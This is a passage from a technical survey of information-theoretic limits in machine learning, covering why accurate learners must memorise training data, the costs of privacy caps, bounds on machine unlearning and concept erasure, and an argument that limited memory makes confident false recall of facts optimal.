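In one of Brown and colleagues' tasks, each example is a string of d bits and the model must name its category. Within each category, a small random set of positions has the same values in every member, and all other bits are random. Their experiments use 500 categories, 500 training examples and 1,000 bits per example, of which about 170 are fixed. Two members of a category agree in 585 positions on average, while unrelated strings agree in 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A model can therefore recognise a new member of a category by counting the positions where it agrees with a single training example.

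However, a learner cannot tell from one example which positions are fixed. If it knew, it could store just 20 of them per category, at about 11 bits each, and an unrelated string would match all 20 only once in a million times. None of those 220 bits would be excess memorisation. With only one example, it has to store enough of the whole string to distinguish 585 matches from 500, and about 83% of the string is noise.

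If there are as many examples as equally common categories, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their category, which Brown and colleagues call singletons. They prove that any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible has an excess memorisation of order nd, where n is the number of examples and d is the number of bits in each. The whole dataset contains about nd bits, so the learner must store a constant fraction of it, whatever its algorithm or type of model. The largest fraction the proof guarantees for this task is about 27% when n is large.

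In a second task, the model predicts the next bit of a string. Each category has a random reference string, and the examples are noisy copies of its beginning. A learner whose error approaches the optimum must store nearly all the information in its singletons. A small loss of accuracy can make this lower bound on memorisation vacuous. If the noise replaces a fifth of the bits with random bits, this happens once the learner's error is 1.2 percentage points above the optimum.

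A learner may have to memorise some examples that are almost useless. Brown and colleagues describe a distribution with 2ⁿ categories, in which about n common ones share half the probability and the rest share the other half. An example from a rare category is almost certainly the only one of its kind in the training data, and that category will almost never come up again. But many common categories also appear only once, so the learner cannot separate the useful single examples from the useless ones.

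### From a correct prediction to stored bits

Brown and colleagues' bound covers only singletons, the categories with exactly one training example. With 1,000 equally common categories and 1,000 examples, about 368 categories are singletons. With 10,000 examples, the expected number is below one, and the bound is no longer useful. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) gives an argument that works for any number n of training examples from a category. The model must decide whether a new point is a fresh member X of the category or an unrelated point, when both are equally likely.

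A model that decides correctly must contain information about X. Suppose it accepts fresh members with probability p and unrelated points with probability q. Its error is then (1 − p + q)/2. Unrelated points follow the same distribution as members of a randomly chosen category, so they differ from X only in their relationship to the model. The data-processing inequality then implies that I(M;X) is at least the KL divergence between a coin with bias p and one with bias q. This is at least 0.23 nats for an error of one third and at least 3.9 nats for an error of 1%, however long the examples are.

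Feldman and colleagues' formula for an error of α is (1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α), which gives 4.5 nats at 1%. This is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that both kinds of error are equally common. A model that accepts every fresh member and 2% of unrelated points also has an error of 1%, but its divergence is only ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The correction changes the constants in their theorems but not the growth rates.

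The model never sees X during training. It knows about X only through the training examples, which resemble X only because they come from the same category. A strong data-processing inequality limits how much information can take this route:

I(M;X) ≤ ρ · I(M;X₁,…,Xₙ).

If the model has one training example, and its coordinates have a correlation of r with those of X, then ρ = r², whether the coordinates are random bits or follow a bell curve. In the task with 585 agreements out of 1,000, r is 0.17 and ρ is about 0.03, so each bit the model stores about the training example provides at most about 0.03 bits about a fresh member. The model must therefore hold at least I(M;X)/ρ bits about its training data. Since I(M;X) has to exceed a constant, this minimum is of order 1/ρ.

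Some of this information concerns the category itself, which a parameter θ describes, and does not count as excess. A second strong data-processing inequality, for the path from θ to the training examples, limits this part to a fraction τ of the total. Hence

excess memorisation ≥ ((1 − τ)/ρ) · I(M;X).

### What more examples change

Feldman and colleagues first apply this to Gaussian clusters. The category's centre is λθ, where θ consists of d independent standard normal numbers, and its members scatter around the centre so that each coordinate has a total variance of 1. The average of the n examples contains everything they reveal about θ, which leads to

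ρ = λ⁴n/(1 + λ²(n − 1)) and τ = λ²n/(1 + λ²(n − 1)).

The denominators cancel, so (1 − τ)/ρ = (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n). The paper sets λ proportional to d^(−1/4), which is just large enough for a learner to succeed with one example. The excess memorisation is then at least of order d/n.

When d = 10,000 and λ² = 0.05, a learner with one example can multiply it coordinate by coordinate with the new point and sum the products. The sum averages 500 for a fresh member and 0 for an unrelated point, with a standard deviation of 100, so a threshold of 250 gives an error below 1%. For these values, the bound for an error of 1% is (380/n) × 3.9 nats, which is about 2,100 bits with one example, 1,070 with two and 540 with four.

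A simple learner achieves the same growth rate up to a logarithmic factor. It averages the examples, keeps the first d/n coordinates of the average and rounds them. Averaging reduces the noise in each coordinate, so fewer coordinates are enough. With four examples, the learner can keep only 2,500 of the 10,000 coordinates and still have an error of about 1%. It needs a few bits for each, so it stores several thousand bits, well above the proven minimum of 540.

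The minimum falls much faster in Brown and colleagues' task with fixed positions, which Feldman and colleagues call the sparse Boolean task. Each additional example eliminates about half of the random positions that agreed by chance in all earlier ones. This doubles the effective correlation with a fresh member and quadruples ρ. The bound is of order d/2^(2n), as long as n is below a small multiple of log d. Feldman and colleagues derive it by subtracting the entire entropy of θ, which is of order √d log d, instead of using τ. A learner that stores about d/2^(2n) of the agreeing positions matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor.

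For Gaussian clusters, the minimum number of bits a learner must store halves when the number of examples rises from one to two, and halves again from two to four. In the sparse task, the first doubling cuts the minimum to a quarter and the second divides the result by 16. Because the data also grow, the fraction of the data that a learner must store falls faster than the number of bits. For Gaussian clusters, doubling the examples reduces this fraction to a quarter.

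Excess memorisation can also almost disappear while the model stays large. In a version of the cluster task with random bits instead of bell curves, a learner can estimate each bit of θ by majority vote across the examples. With 1,000 examples, 10,000 positions and λ² = 0.05, the vote almost certainly recovers θ exactly. The model then stores 10,000 bits, but they describe the category and contain less than 0.01 bits of excess information about the examples.

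Feldman and colleagues prove that the minimums add up for a mixture of many categories, and that each category's contribution depends on how many examples it has. The total falls if a developer collects more examples of the same categories. But a larger collection of real text also includes new rare topics and names, so doubling a training corpus does not necessarily reduce the total.

### What a privacy cap costs

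The lower bound also limits how accurate a private learner can be. Suppose a training method has an order-1 ε of 10, so that the model reveals at most 10 nats about any one record. In the Gaussian example with one training record, the model has at most 10/380 = 0.026 nats of information about a fresh member of the category. By Pinsker's inequality, its error on the category is at least 44%, whereas a learner without the cap can get below 1%.

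Experiments with images also suggest that accurate learning can require memorisation. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained a classifier on photographs in which some classes were deliberately scarce. With a penalty designed to stop memorisation, the classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, though its accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. This fits the theory, but such a strong penalty may also have interfered with ordinary learning. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) argues that atypical examples, such as oddly written digits, are especially sensitive to private training because a model can recognise them only by memorising them.

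Memorising rare features can also help a linear model make correct predictions on rare combinations of features that never occurred in training, as Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*.

*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) shows that in a different class of problems, stochastic convex optimisation, for any learner that memorises there is another that does not and has a comparable generalisation error. This does not contradict the lower bounds, because generalisation error is only the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and a model that ignores its data has no gap but may be useless. The paper also defines memorisation differently, by whether membership inference succeeds. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization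 Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) strengthens the link between membership inference and information. If a model contains little information about which examples were in its training set, any test that recognises a given share of them must wrongly flag nearly the same share of fresh examples.

### From clusters to language models

Feldman and colleagues connect their tasks to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification. Language models represent contexts as points in a space where similar contexts lie close together and usually have similar continuations. Text therefore resembles a mixture of clusters, many of them rare, and a model can predict well in a rare cluster only if it recognises new members from a few examples.

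This picture is plausible, but the theorems do not cover real text. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of real clusters depends on the representation and may not be simple. Brown and colleagues assume that categories are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker results to hold without independence, as long as the learner cannot tell useful details from irrelevant ones. A language model often can, because the millions of web pages it is trained on provide good evidence that the digits of a phone number are useless for predicting other text. The bounds therefore do not show that a model had to memorise such numbers to be accurate.

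The minimum also depends on hidden constants, and it is large only if members of the same category are weakly correlated. If their correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.05, ρ would be 0.25 for a single example, and an error of 1% would require only about 23 bits, even before subtracting information about the category. A good representation places similar contexts close together, which raises the correlation and weakens the bound. Nobody has measured ρ for the rare clusters of a real language model, so we cannot use the theorems to calculate how many bits such a model must store.

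Measurements on language models agree with the general trend. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the information a model stores about its particular dataset from the information it stores about the process that generated the data. As the dataset grew, the information about the dataset itself rose until the model's storage was full, then fell as the model began to generalise. Limited storage could cause that fall by itself, so the fall does not confirm the theory's explanation.

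Stored information also may not be extractable. Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer, and an attacker may have no efficient way to infer it. The Gaussian learner with four examples can keep any quarter of the coordinates, so it can leave out a sensitive one. But a near-optimal learner on the next-bit task must keep almost all the information in its singletons, which also makes later requests to delete those examples harder to fulfil.

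Brown and colleagues tested extraction on their 500-category task. The attacker knew a singleton's category and could see the model's probability for each category on any input. Simple attacks recovered all the bits of the singletons from a logistic regression model and 97.7% from a small neural network. For a task of this size, the lower bound guarantees fewer than 100 excess bits per singleton, out of about 830 random bits, so the models apparently stored far more than anyone has proved necessary. In one training run, an attack on the neural network recovered almost 90% of the bits while the network still misclassified nearly every new member of the singleton categories.

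Attacks on deployed language models have recovered much smaller shares of the training data. Feldman and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who estimated that an attacker could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. That figure is a lower limit on how much the model had stored. The extracted data includes personal addresses, which seem to have little to do with modelling language.

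## Deleting training examples and erasing attributes

Developers sometimes have to remove data from a model after training it. EU data protection law gives people a right to demand that their personal data be erased, and a training set can turn out to contain copyrighted, poisoned or illegal material. Machine unlearning means producing a model close to one trained without the deleted examples. Retraining from scratch does this exactly, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model and requires the developer to keep the remaining data. The developer is the defender here, so a limit on unlearning is bad for safety.

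An unlearner receives a trained model and a request to delete some of its training examples. The usual definition compares the unlearner's output with what it would produce if the developer had trained without those examples and then sent an empty request. The two output distributions must match up to the factor e^ε and the allowance δ used in differential privacy. Because the unlearner processes the model in both cases, it can add noise in both.

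Forget-only methods use just the trained model and the examples to delete. Other methods also keep side information, such as gradients, summary statistics or the remaining training data. Many methods for language models are forget-only or nearly so. A common one is gradient ascent, which adjusts the model to make the unwanted text less probable.

### Different datasets behind the same model

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) show in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that forget-only unlearning can be impossible because training discards information that a later deletion requires. Suppose a classifier flags a blood reading if it is at least as high as the lowest reading from a sick patient in the training data. In one dataset the sick patients' readings are 30, 40 and 90, and in another they are 30, 80 and 90. Both datasets give a threshold of 30. If the patient with the reading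 of 30 asks for deletion, retraining raises the threshold to 40 in the first case and 80 in the second. The unlearner receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it cannot determine which threshold is right.

To turn this into a bound, take N datasets that all contain the examples to delete and all produce the same model. Retraining without those examples would give N different models, each surrounded by a region that doesn't overlap the others. On an empty request, the unlearner must return something close to the model it received. Without this condition, an unlearner that always returned the same useless model would satisfy the definition. So if the unlearner received the i-th retrained model and an empty request, its output would fall in region i with probability at least 1 − u, where u is small.

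When the deletion request arrives, the unlearner has the same input in all N cases, so it has a single output distribution T. The guarantee requires T to give each region a probability of at least e^−ε(1 − u). Since the regions do not overlap, these N probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives

ε ≥ ln N + ln(1 − u).

Radić and colleagues prove this for Rényi divergences of any order above 1. At finite orders, a constant multiplies the second term; at order 2, the constant is 2. If the next-lowest reading could be any of 50 well-separated values and u is 0.01, ε is at least 3.9. An unlearner that picked one of the 50 at random would be right with probability 1/50, or about e^−3.9, so the guarantee is no stronger than what random guessing achieves.

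For two datasets this bound is at most ln 2, or 0.69, which is weak, but comparing the distributions in the other direction gives a stronger bound. A retrained model is outside its own region with probability at most u, so T is outside that region with probability at most e^ε·u. The two regions do not overlap, so T must be outside at least one of them with probability at least 1/2, which means e^ε must be at least 1/(2u). That makes ε at least 3.9 for u = 0.01 and at least 13.1 for u = 10⁻⁶. The guarantee therefore gets worse as the unlearner treats an empty request more faithfully.

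Radić and colleagues find such collisions in several standard learners. One is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Suppose one training example lies on the horizontal axis and all the others lie on a diagonal, which slopes up in one dataset and down in the other. With the example on the axis present, the classifier's weight vector points along the axis in both cases. Without it, the vector turns 45 degrees, up in one case and down in the other. Moving all the points towards the origin lengthens these two vectors and increases the distance between them without limit, so an unlearner that adds a fixed amount of noise has no finite ε that covers every dataset. The learner can avoid this problem by rescaling its vectors to length 1, which doesn't change the predicted class. The distance between them is then always √2, and ε is finite for a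 given amount of noise.

Another of their results covers any learner that minimises its training errors over a class of classifiers, each of which can be identified from τ examples. The training set contains τ + 1 copies of the τ examples that identify one classifier and a single copy of the τ examples that identify another, so the learner picks the first. The request then deletes all the copies of the first classifier's examples. For τ = 10 that means deleting 110 of 120 examples, so the result has little bearing on a request from one person.

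Exact collisions are probably rare in large neural networks because changing one training example usually changes many weights slightly. A version of the theorem covers trained models that are merely close in distribution, but it applies only if training is noisy enough to hide the difference between the datasets. Without enough noise, the weights may contain the information the unlearner needs, and the difficulty is extracting it.

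The bound also does not apply to weaker goals. Radić and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a language model until it stopped recalling Harry Potter content, with little loss of performance on standard benchmarks. This is consistent with the theorem because the fine-tuned model did not have to resemble one that had never seen the books. Other work they cite found that a method can look successful when judged by a model's answers but leave its internal representations close to the original ones.

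### What the model has to remember

A model that contains its whole training set can always support forget-only unlearning, since the unlearner can read out the data and retrain. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much a model M must store about its dataset S. They consider a series of possible requests. Let Wᵢ be the model that retraining after the i-th request would give. The unlearner learns about Wᵢ only through M and the request, so by the data-processing inequality M must supply whatever the request does not. Counting only what each Wᵢ adds to the earlier requests and their retrained models, they get

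I(M;S) ≥ Σ [H(Wᵢ | earlier models, requests so far) − h(β) − β log(q − 1)].

Here β is an upper bound on the probability that the unlearner returns the wrong model, and q is the number of models that retraining could produce. The last two terms come from Fano's inequality. Unlike the bounds on excess memorisation in the previous section, this bound applies even if accurate prediction requires storing almost nothing.

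Suppose a classifier's threshold is the lowest reading among sick patients. There are N = 2²⁰ possible readings and n = 2¹⁰ sick patients, and the range is divided into n equal blocks with one patient at a random place in each. The ordinary model stores only the lowest reading, which takes log(N/n) = 10 bits. If the patients with the lowest readings ask for deletion, the unlearner has to find the next reading up. To handle up to m = 512 deletions, the model must also store the next 512 readings, at 10 bits each. This takes at least m·log(N/n) = 5,120 bits, half the information in the dataset.

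That figure assumes a perfect unlearner. With an error rate of 10%, the minimum is still about 4,370 bits. The bound becomes vacuous when the guarantee allows the unlearner to be wrong as often as a random guess. If the unlearner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of altering a model on an empty request, the bound becomes vacuous at an ε of about 9.2.

The table gives the minimum for other learners, again without errors.

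| Learner | Example | Ordinary model | Minimum for forget-only deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest positive reading | 2²⁰ values, 2¹⁰ examples, 512 deletions | 10 bits | 5,120 bits |
| Choosing the coordinate with the largest total square | 2²⁰ coordinates, 2¹⁰ examples, 512 deletions | 10 bits | 5,120 bits |
| Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients | 8,192 examples, one deletion | 0 bits | 1,623 bits |
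| Filling in a matrix from constraints on its rows | 10,000 entries, 1,000 examples, one deletion | 0 bits | 525 bits |

In the ridge regression example, each category has equally many labels of +1 and −1, so every coefficient is zero. Deleting one example makes its category's coefficient nonzero. The size of the new coefficient depends on how many examples the category had, which a developer can't work out from the old coefficient. But a developer who stored just two numbers per category, the count of examples and the sum of their labels, could compute the exact coefficients after any deletion without keeping the examples.

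### Changing the learner or giving users tickets

The 5,120-bit requirement applies to one way of choosing a threshold. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact unlearning for thresholds needs little storage if the learner chooses its threshold suitably. One such learner first tries the middle of the range. If some examples rule that value out, it records how many and tries the middle of the half that is still possible. It continues until a threshold fits all the data. To delete examples, the unlearner subtracts them from the recorded counts and returns the first threshold with a count of zero. A range of 2²⁰ values requires about 20 counts of 11 bits each, or about 220 bits in total.

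For other tasks, no choice of learner helps. A point function answers "yes" for exactly one value. Ghazi and colleagues prove that any point-function learner that supports exact unlearning must store bits in proportion to the number of possible values, which is about a million bits for 2²⁰ values, ignoring constants. Radić and colleagues point to a 2025 bound by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that also depends on the class of classifiers rather than the learner.

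Ghazi and colleagues avoid such limits by giving each user a ticket to return with a deletion request. For the lowest-reading classifier, the developer arranges the examples as the leaves of a binary tree and computes the lowest reading in every branch. A user's ticket lists the lowest reading in each branch that splits off the path from the root to that user's example. The tickets of everyone who asks for deletion together cover all the remaining data, so the unlearner only needs the lowest reading listed on them. With 1,024 examples, a ticket takes about 220 bits and the developer stores only the model. The scheme moves the storage to the users without reducing it, since all the tickets together are about eleven times as large as the dataset. It also fails if users lose their tickets.

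### Deletions that differential privacy covers in advance

Stored side information can leak in a data breach, which is why Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, study unlearning without it. In their method, the developer trains with enough differential privacy to hide any m records. The model is then already close to one trained without those records, and the unlearner returns it unchanged. Hiding more records takes more noise and costs accuracy. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which the expected loss on new data stays within α of the best possible. For convex losses with d parameters, it is of order

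nεα/√(d·log(1/δ)).

With n = 10⁶ records, ε = 1, α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 27 deletions for d = 10⁴. For d = 10⁹ it is 0.085, so the guarantee does not cover even one deletion.

The limit comes from a worst-case linear loss. Every example is a vector with d coordinates, each +1/√d or −1/√d, and the best model points in the direction of the examples' average. A private algorithm has to estimate d separate averages to find this direction, and a known theorem shows that this takes at least on the order of √(d·log(1/δ))/(εα) records. Huang and Canonne bring in m by copying each of n/m records m times, which makes a dataset of n records. An algorithm that hides m changes to this dataset also hides one change to the original n/m records. Replacing n with n/m in the known theorem and solving for m gives the capacity.

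Huang and Canonne state this limit for every unlearner without side information, but their proof covers only differentially private algorithms. An unlearner that uses the deletion request need not be differentially private. Suppose the model is the average of n records and the unlearner knows n. It can subtract the deleted records exactly, whatever the dimension. For squared error, it can delete on the order of n√α records, or 100,000 in the example, before the remaining average drifts too far. Huang and Canonne's formula for losses of this type gives about 270. The abstract of the journal version of *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* describes the results more narrowly, as bounds for algorithms based on differential privacy.

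The figure for d = 10⁹ is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer can delete a document from a language model with a billion parameters. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so neither the method's guarantee nor its optimality carries over. In the worst case, each parameter estimates a separate average from the data, while a language model's parameters may be largely redundant. The formula also depends on n/√d, not on d alone, so a model with 10¹² parameters and 10¹⁰ training documents would again have a capacity of 27. The bound does rule out a general proof that privacy training of this kind covers many deletions in large models with no further drawback.

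Some records are also much easier to delete than the worst case. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) replace the worst-case privacy loss with a separate loss for each training example. This per-example loss limits how far the model can be from one retrained without that example, and using it gives a better trade-off between accuracy and unlearning.

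### When the developer keeps all the data

Storing everything removes the obstacle in forget-only unlearning, but accuracy can still suffer. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, consider losses shaped like a bowl, with a curvature that stays between fixed limits. They prove that after m deletions from n examples, the smallest achievable excess loss is of order

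1/n + (m/n)²·e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to a factor that depends on the curvature. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the second is the price of deletion. With a million examples and 10,000 deletions, these are 10⁻⁶ and, for small ε, 10⁻⁴. Below about 1,000 deletions, the price is smaller than the sampling error.

The extra error comes from biased requests. If mostly people with high incomes ask for deletion, the remaining data no longer represent the population. The second term disappears when requests are unrelated to the data's content, because the remaining examples are still a random sample and retraining has an error of only about 1/(n − m).

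Regehr and colleagues' proof uses datasets that consist mostly of zeros, with a small share of examples equal to some vector v. An adversary requests the deletion of all the nonzero examples, which leaves the same data for every v. The unlearner still has access to v through the full dataset, but its output must stay close to a reference distribution that does not depend on v. As in the forget-only proof, one distribution has to cover many separate regions. Here the datasets differ before the deletion and coincide afterwards, whereas in the forget-only proof the trained models coincided and the retrained ones differed. The number of clearly different directions for v grows exponentially with d, which is why ε appears divided by roughly d.

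Retraining from scratch achieves an error of order 1/n + (m/n)². For d = 10,000, reducing the (m/n)² term tenfold would require an ε of about 11,500, which offers no protection. Up to constant factors, retraining is therefore the best option for any meaningful guarantee. When ε is much larger than d, Regehr and colleagues' algorithm is far more accurate than retraining because it usually returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the deleted examples. An unlearning certificate with a large ε can thus be valid even though the model has hardly changed.

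Allowing a δ above zero, up to 0.2, does not change the lower bound, because δ only changes a constant in the proof. In differential privacy, however, a positive δ makes a large difference. For δ = 0, Huang and Canonne's limit is of order nεα/d. In the example with 10,000 parameters, that is one deletion, compared with 27 for δ = 10⁻⁶.

Access to the full dataset also allows updates that take less computation. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) continues training the existing model on the remaining data, with a deletion capacity of order n√α that does not depend on d. Regehr and colleagues found an error in its accuracy analysis, but their corrected version has the same rate as retraining from scratch and is also independent of d.

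A developer can also keep only a sample of the remaining data. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) proves that the extra error is then proportional to how much the parameters that fit the deleted data can differ from those that fit the rest. The extra error is also inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a sample 100 times as large reduces it to a tenth.

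### Erasing an attribute from a representation

Sometimes the developer wants to keep every example but remove one attribute from all of them. For instance, a company that screens job applications might use a language model to convert each one into a representation, a list of numbers that other programs can use. The company might want this list to contain nothing about gender. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) compares deleting examples and erasing attributes to removing rows and columns from a table. Removing the gender column is not enough, because other entries, such as the name of a women's college, also reveal gender.

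*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information can remain. Let A be the attribute, X the original representation and Z the new one, which the eraser computes from X without seeing A. Since A adds nothing about Z once X is known,

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

Perfect erasure means I(Z;A) = 0. No classifier, however powerful, can then do better than someone who guesses A without seeing Z. This is a stronger guarantee than that of linear methods, which can block all linear classifiers by giving the groups the same average but may leave patterns that other classifiers detect. With the first term at zero, the information that remains is

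I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A).

H(X|A) equals H(X) − I(A;X), so perfect erasure removes at least as much information as X contains about A. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely representations, half from men and half from women. H(X) is 10 bits and H(X|A) is 9 bits, so perfect erasure must remove at least 1 bit. An eraser can remove exactly 1 bit by pairing each man's representation with a woman's and giving both the same new representation. If the eraser has to keep 9.5 bits, at least 0.5 bits about gender must remain.

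This is closely related to the rate-distortion problem, but erasure minimises the information about A and requires a minimum amount of information about X instead of limiting errors. Xu and Strohmer apply the same trade-off to deleting records. They replace gender with a label that distinguishes the remaining data from a mixture of remaining and deleted data, and they limit what the model's behaviour reveals about this label. An auditor can check this criterion with the released model and the original dataset, whereas the definition at the start of this section requires comparing the model with a retrained one that nobody has.

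### Do the groups overlap?

The example with 1,024 representations assumed that no representation occurs for both men and women. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also assumes such disjoint supports, along with a finite set of representations. Its example is a vocabulary with finitely many words, each belonging to one group. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) objects that continuous representations with many dimensions inevitably overlap between groups, so even the best classifier sometimes gets the attribute wrong.

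The upper limit H(X|A) holds in both cases because its derivation does not use disjoint supports, but it can be very loose when the supports overlap. Suppose X is a single bit that equals 1 for 40% of men and 60% of women. Any Z that depends on X has a different distribution for men and women, so perfect erasure requires a Z that is independent of X and keeps nothing. The limit is still 0.97 bits, because X reveals only 0.03 bits about gender. With more possible representations, the eraser has more options but may still fall short of the limit. For a continuous representation with unlimited precision, H(X|A) is infinite and the limit is vacuous.

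Saillenfest replaces the assumption of disjoint supports with a predictor that reads the attribute from the representation without error. This is effectively the same assumption, since no predictor can be perfect if the same representation occurs in both groups. Saillenfest treats the perfect predictor as an approximation, on the grounds that classifiers are often nearly perfect on modern representations, and then analyses the effect of the predictor's mistakes. The method transforms each group's distribution step by step into a common bell curve. Misclassified examples undergo the wrong transformation, which slows convergence at every step and prevents an exact match.

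Mutual information is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. In a vocabulary, pairing "king" with "queen" preserves as many bits as pairing "king" with "waitress", but the second pairing distorts the meaning for any program that uses the new representations. Saillenfest notes that infinitely many erasers are equally good by this measure, and chooses one that shifts each group's representations roughly in a straight line, because language models often encode an attribute as a direction.

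## Limited memory and false recall of facts

Accurate prediction can require a model to store many details of its training data, but its memory is limited. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that when a model has too little memory for facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, it does best by confidently accepting some false statements as true. This is one explanation for hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. The limit is bad for safety because the defender here is a developer who wants a truthful model.

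### Bits per fact

A model has to judge u plausible statements, of which a random n are true and the rest count as false. Training shows the model all n true statements. The model gives each of the u statements a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Its memory budget is I(W;K), the mutual information between its parameters W and the set K of true statements, which cannot exceed the number of bits the parameters occupy.

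Let P be the distribution of scores on true statements and Q the distribution on false ones. The developer sets a limit on the average error for each kind of statement. Guo and Li prove that when n is large and true statements are very rare,

minimum memory per fact = min KL(P‖Q), over all P and Q within the error limits,

with the KL divergence in bits. The theorem is a variant of the rate-distortion function with separate limits for two kinds of error, and it includes a matching achievability result.

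The converse starts from the data-processing inequality. The model computes its scores from W, so they carry at most I(W;K) bits about which statements are true. Apart from a correction of at most ½ log₂(8n) bits, this information must be at least u times what one score reveals about one random statement. With p = n/u, a single score reveals

p·KL(P‖M) + (1 − p)·KL(Q‖M),

where M = pP + (1 − p)Q is the distribution of scores over all statements. If true statements are very rare, M is almost identical to Q. The part with KL(Q‖M) then becomes negligible, and p·KL(P‖Q) remains. Multiplying by u and dividing by n gives KL(P‖Q) bits per fact.

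Suppose the model must accept every true statement and may accept a fraction f of the false ones. Then P always gives a score of 1, while Q gives it with probability f, so the cost is

KL(P‖Q) = log₂(1/f) bits per fact.

The model needs at least log₂(1/f) bits of memory per fact, which is 6.6 bits for f = 1% and 10 bits for f = 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in f adds 3.3 bits. A counting argument gives the same formula. In any one memory state, the model accepts about fu statements, and the probability that these include all n random facts is about fⁿ. The memory therefore needs at least (1/f)ⁿ possible states, or n log₂(1/f) bits.

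A scheme that Guo and Li adapt from earlier work on data structures reaches this limit. A fixed formula assigns n + 1 random-looking numbers from 0 to 127 to every statement. The memory stores n + 1 weights, not all zero, chosen so that the weighted sum of these numbers is zero for each of the n facts, using arithmetic in the finite field with 128 elements. Such weights always exist because each fact gives one equation, so there are more weights than equations. A statement passes the test if its weighted sum is zero. A false statement passes by chance with probability 1/128, or 0.8%, and the memory uses 7 bits per fact.

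An f of 1% can still mean many errors. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a birthday, where one of 365 dates is right. A model that accepts 1% of wrong dates accepts between three and four per person on average. The formula log₂(1/f) is accurate only if f is much larger than the share of true statements, which is 0.27% for birthdays. For an f of 0.1%, the formula gives about 10 bits, but 8.5 bits are enough to store the right date and reject all the others.

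### Why confident errors save memory

Language models learn by minimising a logarithmic loss. Here, a score of x gives a loss of −ln x on a true statement and −ln(1 − x) on a false one. Guo and Li prove that this loss has a unique optimal solution, which gives every true statement the same high score and each false statement either zero or that same high score. If a fraction q of false statements gets the high score, the model needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 3 bits per fact, q is 12.5%.

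Forgetting some facts to judge the rest more reliably can increase a model's total loss. Suppose true and false statements count equally in the loss. With 3 bits per fact, the model does best by giving a score of 0.89 to all true statements and an eighth of the false ones, and 0 to the rest. The average losses on true and false statements then add up to 0.39. If the model forgot half the facts, it could use the same memory to accept only 0.4% of false statements. But it couldn't distinguish the forgotten facts from the remaining false statements, so it would have to give them all the same score, ideally 0.33, and the total loss would be 0.98. With no memory, the loss would be 1.39.

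A developer cannot fix this afterwards by having the model abstain below some threshold. The falsely accepted statements have exactly the same score as the facts, so any threshold that rejects them rejects every fact too. Declining half of the accepted statements at random would still leave 6.25% of false statements accepted, compared with 0.4% for a model that used its memory from the start to recognise only half the facts. Xu and colleagues give a general bound for this trade-off. With a budget of R nats per fact and a share a of true statements accepted,

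f ≥ exp(−(R + h(a))/a),

where h is the coin entropy from Fano's inequality, also in nats. At 3 bits per fact, accepting 90% of the facts means accepting about 7% of false statements.

The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* presents a different lower bound. A language model's hallucination rate is at least about twice its error rate at classifying texts as valid or invalid, up to an error term. Guo and Li describe the errors in that line of work as guesses about facts the model never saw in training. Their own theorem applies even if the model has seen every fact.

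### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to distinguish 15,145 random strings of 15 letters from all other such strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones, and weighted the two kinds of error differently.

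As predicted, some false strings received the same high scores as the true ones. The KL divergence between the scores on true and false strings was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the networks reached. In one pair of runs, quadrupling the weight on true strings lowered the information in the scores from 1.81 to 1.58 bits per fact. For the losses in these runs, the predicted share of false strings with high scores rises from 33% to 40%. Guo and Li therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting false statements.

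They also made true strings more common. When 30% of all strings were true, the KL divergence was 3.9 bits per fact, but an exact list of the true strings would take only 2.9 bits per fact. The divergence therefore no longer measures the memory needed at that density, although the scores still had the predicted shape.

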